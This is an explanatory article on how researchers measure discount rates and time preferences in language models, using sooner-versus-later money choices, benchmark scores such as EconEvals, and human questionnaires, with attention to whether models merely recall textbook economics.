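# Measuring time preferences in language models and separating them from memorised economics

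## What time preference is and what it can mean for a language model

Time preference is the value a chooser puts on receiving something sooner rather than later. Most people, and most animals, prefer a reward today to the same reward next month. Economists express the strength of that preference as a discount rate. Since the early 1980s they have tried to measure it by experiment, mostly by offering people a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Researchers now give large language models the same kind of choice and calculate from the answers how patient the models appear to be.

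Some researchers want models to stand in for human subjects in surveys and simulations. Others expect people to delegate real decisions to models, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that delegating an allocation decision to a model also gives authority to the preferences behind its choices. Preferences are hard to measure for either use because the models were trained on the economics that the tests come from. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, estimated patience from a job-search problem that John McCall published in 1970. In early trials, many of the models immediately identified McCall's problem.

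### Discount factors, rates and curves

Suppose a person is indifferent between $100 now and $120 in a year. The $120 is their indifference point, the later amount worth as much to them as the given amount now. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use the same figures in their review *Time Discounting*. The discount rate r solves 100 = 120/(1 + r), so r is 20% a year. The discount factor δ expresses the same preference as a present value: δ = 1/(1 + r) = 0.83, so a dollar next year is worth 83 cents today. A single choice only bounds the rate. Someone who takes $100 today over $120 in a year has a rate of at least 20%, and the experimenter has to vary the amounts to narrow it down.

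One indifference point says nothing about other delays. For that, one needs a curve, and three are in common use.

**Exponential discounting** applies the same δ to every period of waiting. An amount A that arrives after D periods has the present value

V = A × δ^D

At a constant discount rate of 20% a year, $100 in three years is worth 100 × 0.833³ today, or about $58. With this exponential discounting, the relative value of two payments depends only on the time between them, so a plan made today still looks right when its date comes. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) shows that only exponential discounting has this property, if discounting depends on the length of the delay and not on the calendar date.

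**Hyperbolic discounting** is steep for short delays and flatter for long ones:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here k sets the steepness and D is the delay in days. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a human benchmark of roughly k = 0.013. At that value, $100 in 100 days is worth 100/2.3, or about $43, today. With k = 0.0016, about an eighth as large, it is worth about $86. The curve also allows preferences to reverse as payments get closer. At k = 0.013, a chooser prefers $100 now to $120 in 30 days, because the $120 is worth only about $86. If both payments are delayed by another 300 days, the chooser prefers the $120, which is worth about $22.70 compared with $20.40 for the $100. The preference switches back to the $100 about 73 days before it is due.

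**Present bias** puts the whole change of mind at the present moment. The value of an immediate reward is simply A, while every later reward takes one extra discount β:

V = A × β × δ^D, for any D above zero

Suppose someone is choosing between $100 today and $110 next week, with β at 0.7 and δ at 0.99 per week. The $110 is worth 110 × 0.7 × 0.99, or about $76, so they take the $100 today. If both payments are delayed by another ten weeks, β reduces both by the same proportion and no longer affects the choice. They then compare 110 × 0.99, or about $109, with $100, and choose to wait for the larger payment. Cohen and colleagues cite one estimate from household wealth and borrowing that puts β at 0.50 and the yearly δ at 0.96, which means people are very impatient when a reward is available now but fairly patient when choosing between later dates.

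### Units

To interpret a δ, we need to know the length of its period, which differs between studies. Most human estimates are annual. In the job-search prompt of Cook and colleagues, wages and benefits are paid by the day, so their δ is daily, and its average mostly falls between 0.2 and 0.8. An annual δ of 0.8 equals a discount rate of 25%, which is common in human studies, but a daily δ of 0.8 makes a dollar ten days away worth 0.8¹⁰ dollars, or about 11 cents.

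The daily δ is the 365th root of the annual δ, so a rate of 5% a year gives a daily δ of about 0.999866. Small differences in daily δ compound into large differences in the annual rate. A daily δ of 0.99 implies a rate of some 3,800% a year, even though it is close to 1, the value for perfect patience. A test with daily periods therefore has to measure δ to the fourth decimal place to distinguish between ordinary human rates.

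A hyperbolic k has no fixed equivalent in δ, because its implied rate falls as the delay grows. The safest comparison is in money:

| Discounting | $100 in 10 days | $100 in 100 days | $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | $99.87 | $98.67 | $95.24 |
| 20% a year | $99.50 | $95.13 | $83.33 |
| k = 0.0016 per day | $98.43 | $86.21 | $63.13 |
| k = 0.013 per day | $88.50 | $43.48 | $17.41 |
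| δ = 0.8 per day | $10.74 | under 1 cent | under 1 cent |

The value of a delayed reward also depends on the shape of the discount curve. If an exponential chooser and a hyperbolic chooser both value $100 in 100 days at $43.48, the exponential chooser would value $100 in a year at about $5 and the hyperbolic chooser at about $17. The discount rate also depends on how it is defined. Cohen and colleagues define it as −ln δ, where δ is the discount factor, rather than 1/δ − 1. The two formulas give almost the same result for a rate of 5% a year, but for a δ of 0.8 the first gives 22% and the second 25%.

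### Inferring a preference from choices

Economists can't observe a discount rate directly, so they infer it from choices, a method called revealed preference. A chooser who is consistent enough behaves as if maximising some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), and the choices narrow down which function it could be. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea from Paul Samuelson's first consistency condition in 1938 to Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits a well-behaved utility function exactly when it satisfies a condition now called the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which roughly rules out circular choices.

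When choosing between a sooner and a later reward, a model should be more likely to wait if the premium for waiting is larger and less likely if the wait is longer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) fitted the choices of a range of models against delay and premium, and most did not show this pattern. Fitting a discounting formula to such choices will still produce a k or a δ, but that value does not reflect a steady trade-off. Passing this test does not prove that a model has a time preference, because a program that applied a textbook rule without error would also pass.

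The inference is unreliable even when human subjects are consistent. Frederick and colleagues collected the estimates published up to 2002 and found annual discount rates from −6% to infinity, with no sign that the range was narrowing. They give several reasons for this, three of which researchers have studied ever since.

The first is the market interest rate. Someone who can save and borrow freely at 5% should take whichever payment is worth more at that rate, however impatient they are, and then save or borrow to spend the money when they want, so their choice would reveal the bank's rate. Cohen and colleagues add that people rarely spend a payment on the day it arrives, although most studies assume they do. In one experiment they cite, more than half of the participants who chose an immediate cheque over a larger one two weeks later took over two weeks to cash it.

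The curvature of utility also affects estimated discount rates. If each extra dollar gives less satisfaction than the last, part of the apparent rate has nothing to do with time. Indifference between $100 now and $200 in a year implies an annual rate of 100% if utility is proportional to the amount, but 41% if utility is its square root. Researchers disagree about how much to correct for this. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, reports that correcting for curvature measured from gambles lowers the estimates a great deal, while correcting for curvature measured from choices over time hardly changes them.

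People can also prefer money now because a promised payment might not arrive. Frederick and colleagues describe a Dutch experiment in which 82% of respondents preferred 100 florins now to 110 in a month. When each payment had only a 50% chance of being made, 39% preferred the immediate one. Much of the apparent impatience may have been a preference for certainty. Cheung concludes that the field has no gold standard of measurement, so any comparison between a model and "the human discount rate" relies on an uncertain human figure.

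### What a language model brings to the test

A language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict the next fragment of text, using a vast amount of human writing. They then usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers, which rewards qualities such as caution, helpfulness and politeness. When a user supplies a prompt, the model assigns a score to every fragment that might come next, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a fragment. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the top-scoring fragment, while at higher settings the same question can get different answers. A prompt may include a persona, which describes a character the model should answer as. Some models also produce a reasoning trace, which is working they write before the final answer.

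When a model "chooses" $120 in a year, it has produced the text that names that option. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* treats the scores on the option labels as a utility index, which makes it possible to use the methods of choice modelling. Those methods fit, but most of the psychology behind them does not apply to a model. People discount the future partly because they may die before it comes or cannot picture it well, whereas a model will not spend the money on either date. Cook and colleagues say plainly that language models do not want anything, and look instead for regularities that training has left in the choices. They suspect that human feedback pushes models towards impatience, since users reward a direct answer over follow-up questions. This is a conjecture about where a tendency might come from, and their job-search estimates cannot confirm it.

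The confounds in human studies probably affect a language model too, even though it has no bank account, because they are present in the text it learned from. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a list of choices between up to 20 cents in one week and 20 cents in four weeks, then asked for explanations. Google's Gemini justified its answer by the time value of money, the principle that money in hand can earn a return. This is the same market-interest problem that arises with people, although Gemini has nothing to invest. Economists are reassured about using imaginary payments with people because they can pay some participants and compare the results, but nobody can run that check on a model.

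### Three roles a prompt can assign

A prompt can ask the model to choose for itself, to choose on behalf of a user, or to imitate a person. A discount rate means something different in each case.

When the model imitates a person, its answers should be judged against human data, so if the people it imitates are impatient, its answers should be too. When it chooses for a user, its answers should be judged against that user's aims and circumstances. A person with expensive credit-card debt, for example, should get different advice from a person with idle savings. If the user states the interest rate and asks which payment is worth more, the question becomes arithmetic and tests competence. When the model chooses for itself, there is no outside standard, and a discount rate would describe the model's own disposition only in this case.

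The role a model is told to play changes its measured time preferences. In separate runs, Mazyaki and colleagues told the models to act as an AI agent, to forget being an AI and answer as a human, or to answer as a finance minister. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, whose answers best followed such instructions, leaned towards the later payment as an AI and as a finance minister, and towards the earlier one as a human in a national disaster. Roles can also make a model's choices less consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which personas such as "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

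Many prompts leave the model's role unspecified or mix two roles. The job-search prompt of Cook and colleagues first gives the model a part to play, that of a worker, and then instructs it to maximise lifetime income. The question "Which option would you prefer?" on its own assigns no role. Given that wording, Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen often declined to choose, and some of the other answers came with the explanation that they described a typical human.

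### A working definition, and the knowledge problem

For a language model, a preference can mean a tendency to make the same choice when the options are reordered or relabelled, or when the question is reworded or repeated. Changes to the amounts, the delays or the person who receives the money should still matter. This definition does not require the model to want anything. It distinguishes coherence about the economic content of a choice from indifference to features with no economic content, which *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also found do not always occur together.

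It is unclear whether language models have stable preferences, and the answer is partly a matter of degree. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that the stated preferences of nine models held up when they changed the temperature, the prompt and the order of options, and that the choice of model mattered more than the wording. But they tested preferences about flights, restaurants and consumer products, and stability there may not extend to preferences about delay. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites several studies in which option order and surface form changed the answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also reports large inconsistencies, but makes the fair point that people are inconsistent too, so a model should be judged by whether it departs from a single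 utility function more than they do.

The knowledge problem is that a model may give a stable answer because it recalls one. Cook and colleagues warn that a model that recognises the type of question may end up "acting more like an economics student than a simulated agent". It might reproduce the textbook solution, which would make it look rational, or the published findings about people, which would make it look human. An explanation that Mazyaki and colleagues obtained from DeepSeek illustrates the second possibility. DeepSeek described the list of choices as a classic experiment, cited the economist David Laibson on hyperbolic discounting, and presented its answer as a simulation of a likely human response. This explanation doesn't prove how the answer arose, and when the question was asked again, the switching point moved from the seventh question to the fifth. But the discount rate computed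 from the first answer could just as well be a summary of the literature. Repeating the question or swapping its options cannot settle this, because the model can recognise the experiment every time. It would help to disguise the experiment while keeping its mathematics the same. If the measured patience changes when the model no longer recognises the experiment, the knowledge effect may explain the change. If the model applies the same textbook rate under every disguise, that counts as a preference under the definition, wherever the model learned it, much as it would for a person who studied finance and now discounts everything at 5%.

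## Choices between money now and more money later

A choice between a sum now and a larger sum later is the simplest test of time preference to run on a language model. The question fits in one sentence, the answer is a letter, and researchers can ask it thousands of times without the model seeing its earlier answers. However, it is probably also the test discussed most in a model's training data. Studies between 2023 and 2026 used it to estimate annual discount rates from under 4% to about 200%. Besides testing different models, these studies varied the wording of the question, the role it assigned and the treatment of inconsistent answers.

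### From answers to a rate

Suppose a researcher offers a model either $100 now or X dollars in one year, with X taking every whole-dollar value from $101 to $120. The researcher asks each question 20 times, each time in a new conversation. Replies vary, so a single one says little about a close choice. In half of the repetitions the later payment comes first, because models can favour an option for its position. Here are some invented answers:

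| Later payment | Times the model chose to wait, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| $101 to $104 | 0 |
| $105 | 4 |
| $106 | 10 |
| $107 | 16 |
| $108 to $120 | 20 |

The model switches at $106, its indifference point, where it picks each payment half of the time. Solving 100 = 106/(1 + r) gives a discount rate of 6% a year, or a δ of 0.943.

The researcher then repeats the procedure at other delays to find the shape of the discount curve. With a five-year delay, a chooser who discounts exponentially at 6% switches at 100 × 1.06⁵, or about $134. A hyperbolic chooser with the same one-year switch has a k of 0.06 per year and switches at 100 × (1 + 0.06 × 5), or $130. The difference is only about $4, so at low rates the researcher needs long delays and small steps in the amounts to tell the two curves apart.

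The range of amounts limits which discount rates the test can measure. If a model always chooses the earlier payment, its answers give only a lower bound on its rate, and if it always chooses the later one, they give only an upper bound. Standard questionnaires such as the 27-item Kirby questionnaire work on the same principle but use a fixed set of pairs instead of a fine grid.

### Fitting inconsistent answers

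Models' actual answers are often less orderly than these. A model may wait for $105 more often than for $106, or never settle on one option. Researchers have handled this in three ways.

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, used a random-utility model, which treats each choice as a comparison of present values with some noise. If V₁ is the present value of the sooner payment and V₂ that of the later one, the probability of waiting is

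P(wait) = V₂^(1/μ) / (V₁^(1/μ) + V₂^(1/μ))

The parameter μ measures the noise. When it is close to zero, the chooser almost always takes the more valuable option, and when it is very large, the chooser picks each option about half the time. In the invented example, a rate of 6% makes the two payments equal in value at $106, so the formula gives 50%. With μ at 0.007, it gives about 79% at $107, close to the 16 out of 20 in the table. A computer searches for the values of r and μ that make the observed answers most probable, which is called maximising the likelihood. This method uses every answer and separates impatience from inconsistency. It also assumes exponential discounting and utility proportional to the amount, so any curvature of utility biases the estimated rate.

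A second method estimates the discount at each delay separately before assuming any shape for discounting over time. For each delay, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the share of choices for the later payment. The indifference point is the later amount at which this curve crosses 50%. Dividing the immediate amount by the indifference point gives the value today of a dollar at that delay, which is 100/106 in the example. They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to these values and measured which fit better.

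In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) compared the model's answers with those of a perfectly consistent chooser. This chooser waits only if the later payment is above a certain amount, so a graph of its choices is a single step. They tried many interest rates, each of which puts the step at a different amount, and kept the rate whose step was closest to the model's answers. The remaining distance between the step and the answers measures how inconsistent the model was.

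Each method can produce a number even when a model's answers don't trade off money against time. If the model ignores the amounts, the likelihood method gives a very large μ and a meaningless r, and the logistic curve may never cross 50%. The first study in this line of work ran into this problem immediately.

### The first results: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Goli and Singh (*Marketing Science*, 2024) tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They prompted each model to assume it was a survey participant paid in tokens. The models sometimes answered that an AI has no preferences, so the researchers inserted a reply in which the model had already agreed to take part. The sooner payment was always 1,000 tokens in one month rather than immediately, which kept present bias out of the estimates. The later payment came one to 36 months after that and gave an annual return of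 5% to 200%.

GPT-3.5 chose to wait 22% of the time on average, and this share hardly changed when the return rose from 5% to 200%. When both payments fell on the same date, it picked the larger one 74% of the time, so it could compare amounts, though unreliably. Goli and Singh concluded that it had a lexicographic preference, meaning it ranked options by date and considered the amount only to break ties. A model that strictly followed this rule would never wait, so the 22% would have to come from randomness in its answers. They did not estimate a discount rate for GPT-3.5 because no standard discounting model fits choices that ignore the size of the reward.

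GPT-4 chose to wait even less often, 16% of the time, but it did wait more often for higher returns, so a discount rate could describe its choices. Goli and Singh pooled the languages into two groups and estimated rates between 172% and 221% a year, while the human studies they used for comparison all reported rates below 100%. The imaginary currency explains only part of the gap. With US dollars and an English prompt, the estimate was 119%, which makes $100 now worth as much as $219 in a year. Human experiments in dollars had found rates of 4% to 30%.

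When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to think step by step and explain its decision before choosing, it waited 34.5% of the time, and the pooled estimates fell to between 121% and 147%. The model's choice then depends on the text it has just written, so asking for reasons does not simply uncover an existing preference. Goli and Singh sorted the explanations by topic and found that most concerned risk, the return on investing the money elsewhere, and urgent needs. The explanations mentioned risk more as the delay grew and investment less as the offered return rose. Economists use the same considerations to explain why human choices are a poor guide to pure time preference. A model trained on economics can list them whether or not they affected its earlier, unexplained choices, so the more patient answers might also draw more on textbooks.

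The language of the prompt also affected the choices. German and Mandarin speakers can use the present tense for tomorrow's events, while English speakers usually need "will" or "going to". Research on people has linked the first kind of grammar to more saving and planning. GPT-4 was also more patient in languages of that kind, with a rate between 172% and 195%, compared with 195% to 221% in the others. The differences between individual languages were much larger. GPT-4 chose to wait 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian. The ranking of the languages differed between the two models and changed again when GPT-4 explained its choices. Goli and Singh concluded that treating the choices as a measure of preferences could be misleading, and that the written reasons were more useful as a source of hypotheses to test on people.

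Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, held the later payment at $1,000, delayed it by between one month and 50 years, and varied the immediate payment from $0 to $1,000. They put each of the 217 resulting combinations to each model 100 times. For each delay, they found the immediate amount at which the model chose each payment half of the time, then fitted a hyperbolic curve to these amounts.

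Each model had to pass a competence test before anything was fitted. Its valuation of $1,000 had to fall as the delay grew, and it had to prefer some money to none. Only three of the nine models passed: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two of Meta's Llama 2 models failed because they preferred $0 now to a positive sum later. GPT-3.5's failure agrees with the earlier finding that the date overrode the amount in its choices.

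All three remaining models discounted more steeply than the human subjects of a 1991 experiment whose design the researchers followed. The hyperbolic curve accounted for 99% of the variation in GPT-4's switching points and 97% in GPT-4 Turbo's, but only 57% in Gemini's, so a single k is a poor summary of Gemini's choices. Ross and colleagues had changed the wording of the original experiments, but they acknowledged that they could not rule out memorised answers. The models' steeper discounting counts against exact recitation of the published human results, which would have matched the human curve. The models could still have reproduced the well-known conclusion that people are impatient without reproducing how impatient they are.

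### Hyperbolic curves in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, studied the shape of the discount curve as well as its steepness. Their wider project tested whether a language model's preferences fit a single utility function. In the discounting test, they offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 in one to 60 months. They described two states of the world, asked which one the model would prefer, and allowed only A or B as a reply. The model was therefore choosing for itself rather than advising a user, and it could not write out any reasoning before answering.

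The shape of the discount curve is easier to see when discounting is steep. Suppose a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,250 in 12 months, so that a dollar 12 months away is worth $0.80 now. If the curve is exponential, a dollar 48 months away is worth 0.80⁴, or about $0.41, and the model should be indifferent between $1,000 now and about $2,440 then. If the curve is hyperbolic, the same dollar is worth $0.50 and the indifference point is $2,000. The difference of more than $400 is easy to detect on a reasonably fine grid of amounts.

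The hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's values closely, and the exponential curve fitted them poorly. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, fitted the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse. Mazeika and colleagues called this highly significant, arguing that hyperbolic discounting places greater weight on long-term outcomes and that larger models therefore place considerable weight on the future.

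The shape alone does not support that conclusion. A hyperbolic curve flattens at long delays, but how much value remains depends on k. At the human benchmark of k = 0.013 a day, $100 in five years is worth about $4 today, whereas an exponential discounter at 5% a year values it at $78. The paper's discussion of the result compares how well the curves fit but gives no values of k. It also leaves out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so the trend describes only the remaining models.

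The trend could also reflect knowledge of the research, because hyperbolic discounting is one of the best-known findings about human choice, and the models whose choices fit it best also scored highest on a test of academic knowledge. A larger model might have absorbed the human pattern from ordinary writing about money or from research on discounting, or developed it in some other way. Any of these would produce a better hyperbolic fit in more knowledgeable models.

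### Choosing for a user: the EconEvals patience test

The most thorough of these experiments is the patience test of Fish and colleagues, economists and computer scientists mostly at Harvard. It covers 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model is told that it is choosing for a user between $100 right now and an amount X at a later date, and that it should give its reasoning followed by an answer of A or B. The prompt includes no information about the user's age, savings or plans.

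There are four delays, each with its own grid of amounts:

| Delay | Later payment | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $100.10 to $105.00 | 10 cents |
| 6 months | $100.50 to $115.00 | 50 cents |
| 1 year | $101 to $120 | $1 |
| 5 years | $111 to $250 | $1 |

That makes 240 amounts. Each is offered 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order, so every model answers 4,800 questions. The range of amounts suits low discount rates. A chooser with the human benchmark k of 0.013 a day would want $139 to wait 30 days, so would take the $100 in every question.

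From the answers the researchers calculate a "litmus score" and a reliability score, and from a separate set of questions a competency score.

The litmus score is the annual interest rate that best fits the model's choices. The researchers compound it continuously, so a chooser with rate r is indifferent between $100 now and $100 × e^(rT) after T years. In the invented answers above, the model switches at $106 after one year, which gives r = ln 1.06, or 5.8%. This is the same preference as the 6% calculated earlier.

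The reliability score is one minus the average gap between the model's answers and the best-fitting step. In the invented example, the step jumps from never waiting to always waiting at $106. Below that amount, the model sometimes waits when it should not. With straight lines between the points on the graph, the average error is 10% between $104 and $105 and 35% between $105 and $106. Above $106, the model sometimes fails to wait, with the same average errors in reverse order. The total area of the gap is therefore 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.90. The grid runs from $101 to $120, a width of 19, so the average gap is 0.90/19, or 0.047. This gives a reliability score of 0.95. A model that answered at random would score 0.5.

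For the overall reliability score, the researchers fit a single discount rate to all four delays. A model that is perfectly consistent at each delay but applies a different rate to each one therefore loses points. The score measures both how noisy the answers are and how far the model departs from exponential discounting.

The score also needs to be read alongside the rate. A model that always chose the later payment, whatever the amount, would have perfect reliability and a rate below 1%. A model that waited 22% of the time regardless of the amount (22% was GPT-3.5's average in the earlier study) would score 0.78 on the one-year questions, and its fitted step would lie above the highest offer. A high reliability score shows a trade-off only when the fitted step lies well inside the range of amounts, as it generally does for the models in this test.

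The competency score comes from a treatment in which the prompt also says that the user wants decisions consistent with a stated annual interest rate, continuously compounded. The researchers tried every whole-number rate from 1% to 20% at all four delays. For each combination, they used the two amounts on the grid just below the correct switching point and the two just above it. At 6% and one year, the switching point is $106.18, so the model has to reject $105 and $106 and accept $107 and $108. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 0.5. Fish and colleagues describe the earlier test by Ross and colleagues as closer to a reliability test, because it checked whether the answers agreed with one another, not whether they were correct.

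### The implied interest rates

The models appear here from most to least patient. The column for overall rate gives the litmus score.

| Model | Overall rate | 1 month | 1 year | 5 years | Reliability | Competency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0.94 | 0.97 |
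| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 6.6% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
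| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 12.1% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 12.4% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 0.75 | not tested |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 8.4% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Fourteen of the 16 models have overall discount rates between 3.8% and 7.5%, far below the rates above 100% that Goli and Singh estimated for GPT-4. The range of amounts cannot explain the difference, because the earlier study also offered returns of 5% and 10%, which GPT-4 mostly turned down. The models are newer, but the task also changed. They chose for a user, in dollars, and wrote out their reasoning, whereas GPT-4 mostly chose as a survey participant, in tokens, and without explanation. No experiment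 has changed these features one at a time, so the fall in rates does not measure how much more patient language models have become.

Reliability tends to be higher in newer models, and Fish and colleagues conclude that these models have more coherent time preferences. But newer models are not always more patient. The discount rate rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

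In hyperbolic discounting, the discount rate keeps falling as the delay grows. Fourteen of the 16 models had a higher rate at one month than at one year, which fits this pattern, but 12 of the 16 had a higher rate at five years than at one year, which does not. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's curve was hyperbolic, but it does not look hyperbolic here. A hyperbolic curve that matched its 12.7% rate at one month would give about 12% at one year and 10% at five years, but its actual rates were 5.7% and 6.0%.

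Fish and colleagues suggest that models may account for the inconvenience of waiting, which matters most when the wait is short and the gain is small. This explanation fits GPT-4o better. A 6% interest rate plus a flat charge of 56 cents for any wait produces a rate of 12.7% at one month, 6.5% at one year and 6.1% at five years. The month-long questions may therefore measure the flat charge more than a discount rate.

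Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave this kind of reason in one of the 20 trials in which the later payment was $105 in one month. Its explanation described 5% a month as a very high return, but it took the $100, citing liquidity, the risk that the payment might never arrive, and the burden of keeping track of a future payment for only $5. The model's one-month rate of 24.8% is hard to reconcile with the paper's method, which is described as a search that stops at 20%. The exact figure is therefore less certain than the finding that this model was the least patient over one month.

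### Robustness to a changed prompt

To see whether small changes in the prompt would alter the rates, Fish and colleagues added a name for the user. They took 36 names from a 2004 study of hiring discrimination, nine each that Americans typically associate with white women, white men, African-American women and African-American men. They repeated the one-year test on six models. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in the rates, while the name explained 0.31%, no more than chance would produce.

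One model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, did respond to gender, with an average rate of 13.0% for women's names and 12.3% for men's. The researchers note that a large international survey of economic preferences also found that women were less patient. The effect is small, but if the model learned this association from such findings, a published result about people has changed a choice the model made for an individual user.

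The test shows that the rates do not depend on one exact wording, but it shows little more, because changing a name does not change the question. All 36 versions still offer $100 now or a larger sum later and ask the model to choose for a user, so the model can recognise the experiment in each one. Other studies have changed the framing more, with less reassuring results. Fish and colleagues treat their scores mainly as a way to rank models, and leave open whether an implied interest rate carries over to other settings.

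### What a high competency score rules out

All 15 models that took the competency test scored at least 0.94. They nearly always chose correctly when the prompt stated a rate, even for amounts close to the switching point, so inability to calculate cannot account for much of what they did when the prompt stated none. A model that could not compound interest over five years might accept or reject the later payment more or less at random, or switch at an amount that came from bad arithmetic, and its implied rate would then reflect its mathematical ability. The test also shows that the models understood the format and could act on another person's time preference.

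Competency does not show where a model's rate comes from when the user has not given one. The model could use a rate it remembers. For example, it might recall that savings accounts pay about 5%, calculate that $100 would grow to about $105 in a year, and choose the later payment whenever it exceeds that amount. Such a model would have a low implied rate, high reliability and perfect competency. If anything, skill at calculating makes this strategy easier.

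The results fit this account fairly well. Most of the overall rates fall in the range that savings accounts, bonds and diversified share funds have commonly returned. GPT-5, the most reliable model, had nearly the same rate at every delay, between 4.7% and 5.4%, which would be expected if it compared each offer with one remembered interest rate. The rise between one and five years in several Claude models might have a similar source, since a financial adviser could reasonably compare a short wait with a savings account and a long one with shares. This is a conjecture, but the models' written explanations could help to check it. Gemini 3 Pro Preview fits poorly because it turned down a return that it had identified as far above the market's.

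The market rate is the right standard for any user who can save and borrow freely, so a well-informed adviser with no time preference could give the same answers as GPT-5.

To test whether a model is doing investment arithmetic, an experiment could vary the market rate and leave the user's preference unstated. The prompt might say that the user's bank pays 1% on savings, or 10%. If the switching point moved with the bank's rate, the model would be doing investment arithmetic, and if it stayed near 5%, the model would be applying its own rate or a memorised one. The competency treatment instead tells the model which rate to use.

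## Human questionnaires and budget tasks given to models

Several researchers have given language models tests that psychologists and economists wrote for people. This makes it easy to compare the models with published human results, but the questions, scoring keys and usual findings are probably in the models' training data. *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, the guide to the free software package beezdiscounting, lists some of the best-known questions next to the discount parameter each one tests. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published the answers of 2,058 Americans to a long survey that includes tests of discounting and present bias, so newer models may have been trained on individual answers as well as summaries of them.

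### Kirby's 27 questions

Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999), in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, offered 56 heroin users and 60 other people a series of choices between a sum today and a larger sum a week to six months later. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving one of the rewards they chose. One of the 27 questions offers $80 today or $85 in 157 days. On a hyperbolic curve, a chooser is indifferent between them if 80 = 85/(1 + 157k), so

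k = (85/80 − 1) / 157 = 0.0004

Someone who waits for the $85 has a k below 0.0004, and someone who takes the $80 has a higher one. The whole questionnaire has three questions at each of nine levels of k: 0.00016, 0.0004, 0.001, 0.0025, 0.006, 0.016, 0.041, 0.1 and 0.25.

Suppose a person takes the immediate money in the nine questions at the three lowest levels and waits in the other 18. Their k is somewhere between 0.001 and 0.0025, but their answers don't give a more precise value. Kirby's scoring rule, described in *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)* for users of the clinical testing program CamCOPS, takes the geometric mean of the two levels, √(0.001 × 0.0025) = 0.0016. If no single k fits all the answers, the score is the k that fits the most answers, and the consistency is the share of answers it fits. The nine levels give ten basic scores, one for each of the eight gaps between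 levels and one for each end. Ties and tiny differences between questions at the same level add a few more.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the questionnaire to two small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and to Gemini and Claude. The Qwen models had to answer with a single word, "now" or "later".

| Chooser | k | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, default persona | 0.0025 | 89% |
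| Qwen3-4B, heroin-user persona | 0.0041 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B, default persona | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin-user persona | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Human controls, 1999 | 0.013 | 96% |
| Heroin users, 1999 | 0.025 | 94% |

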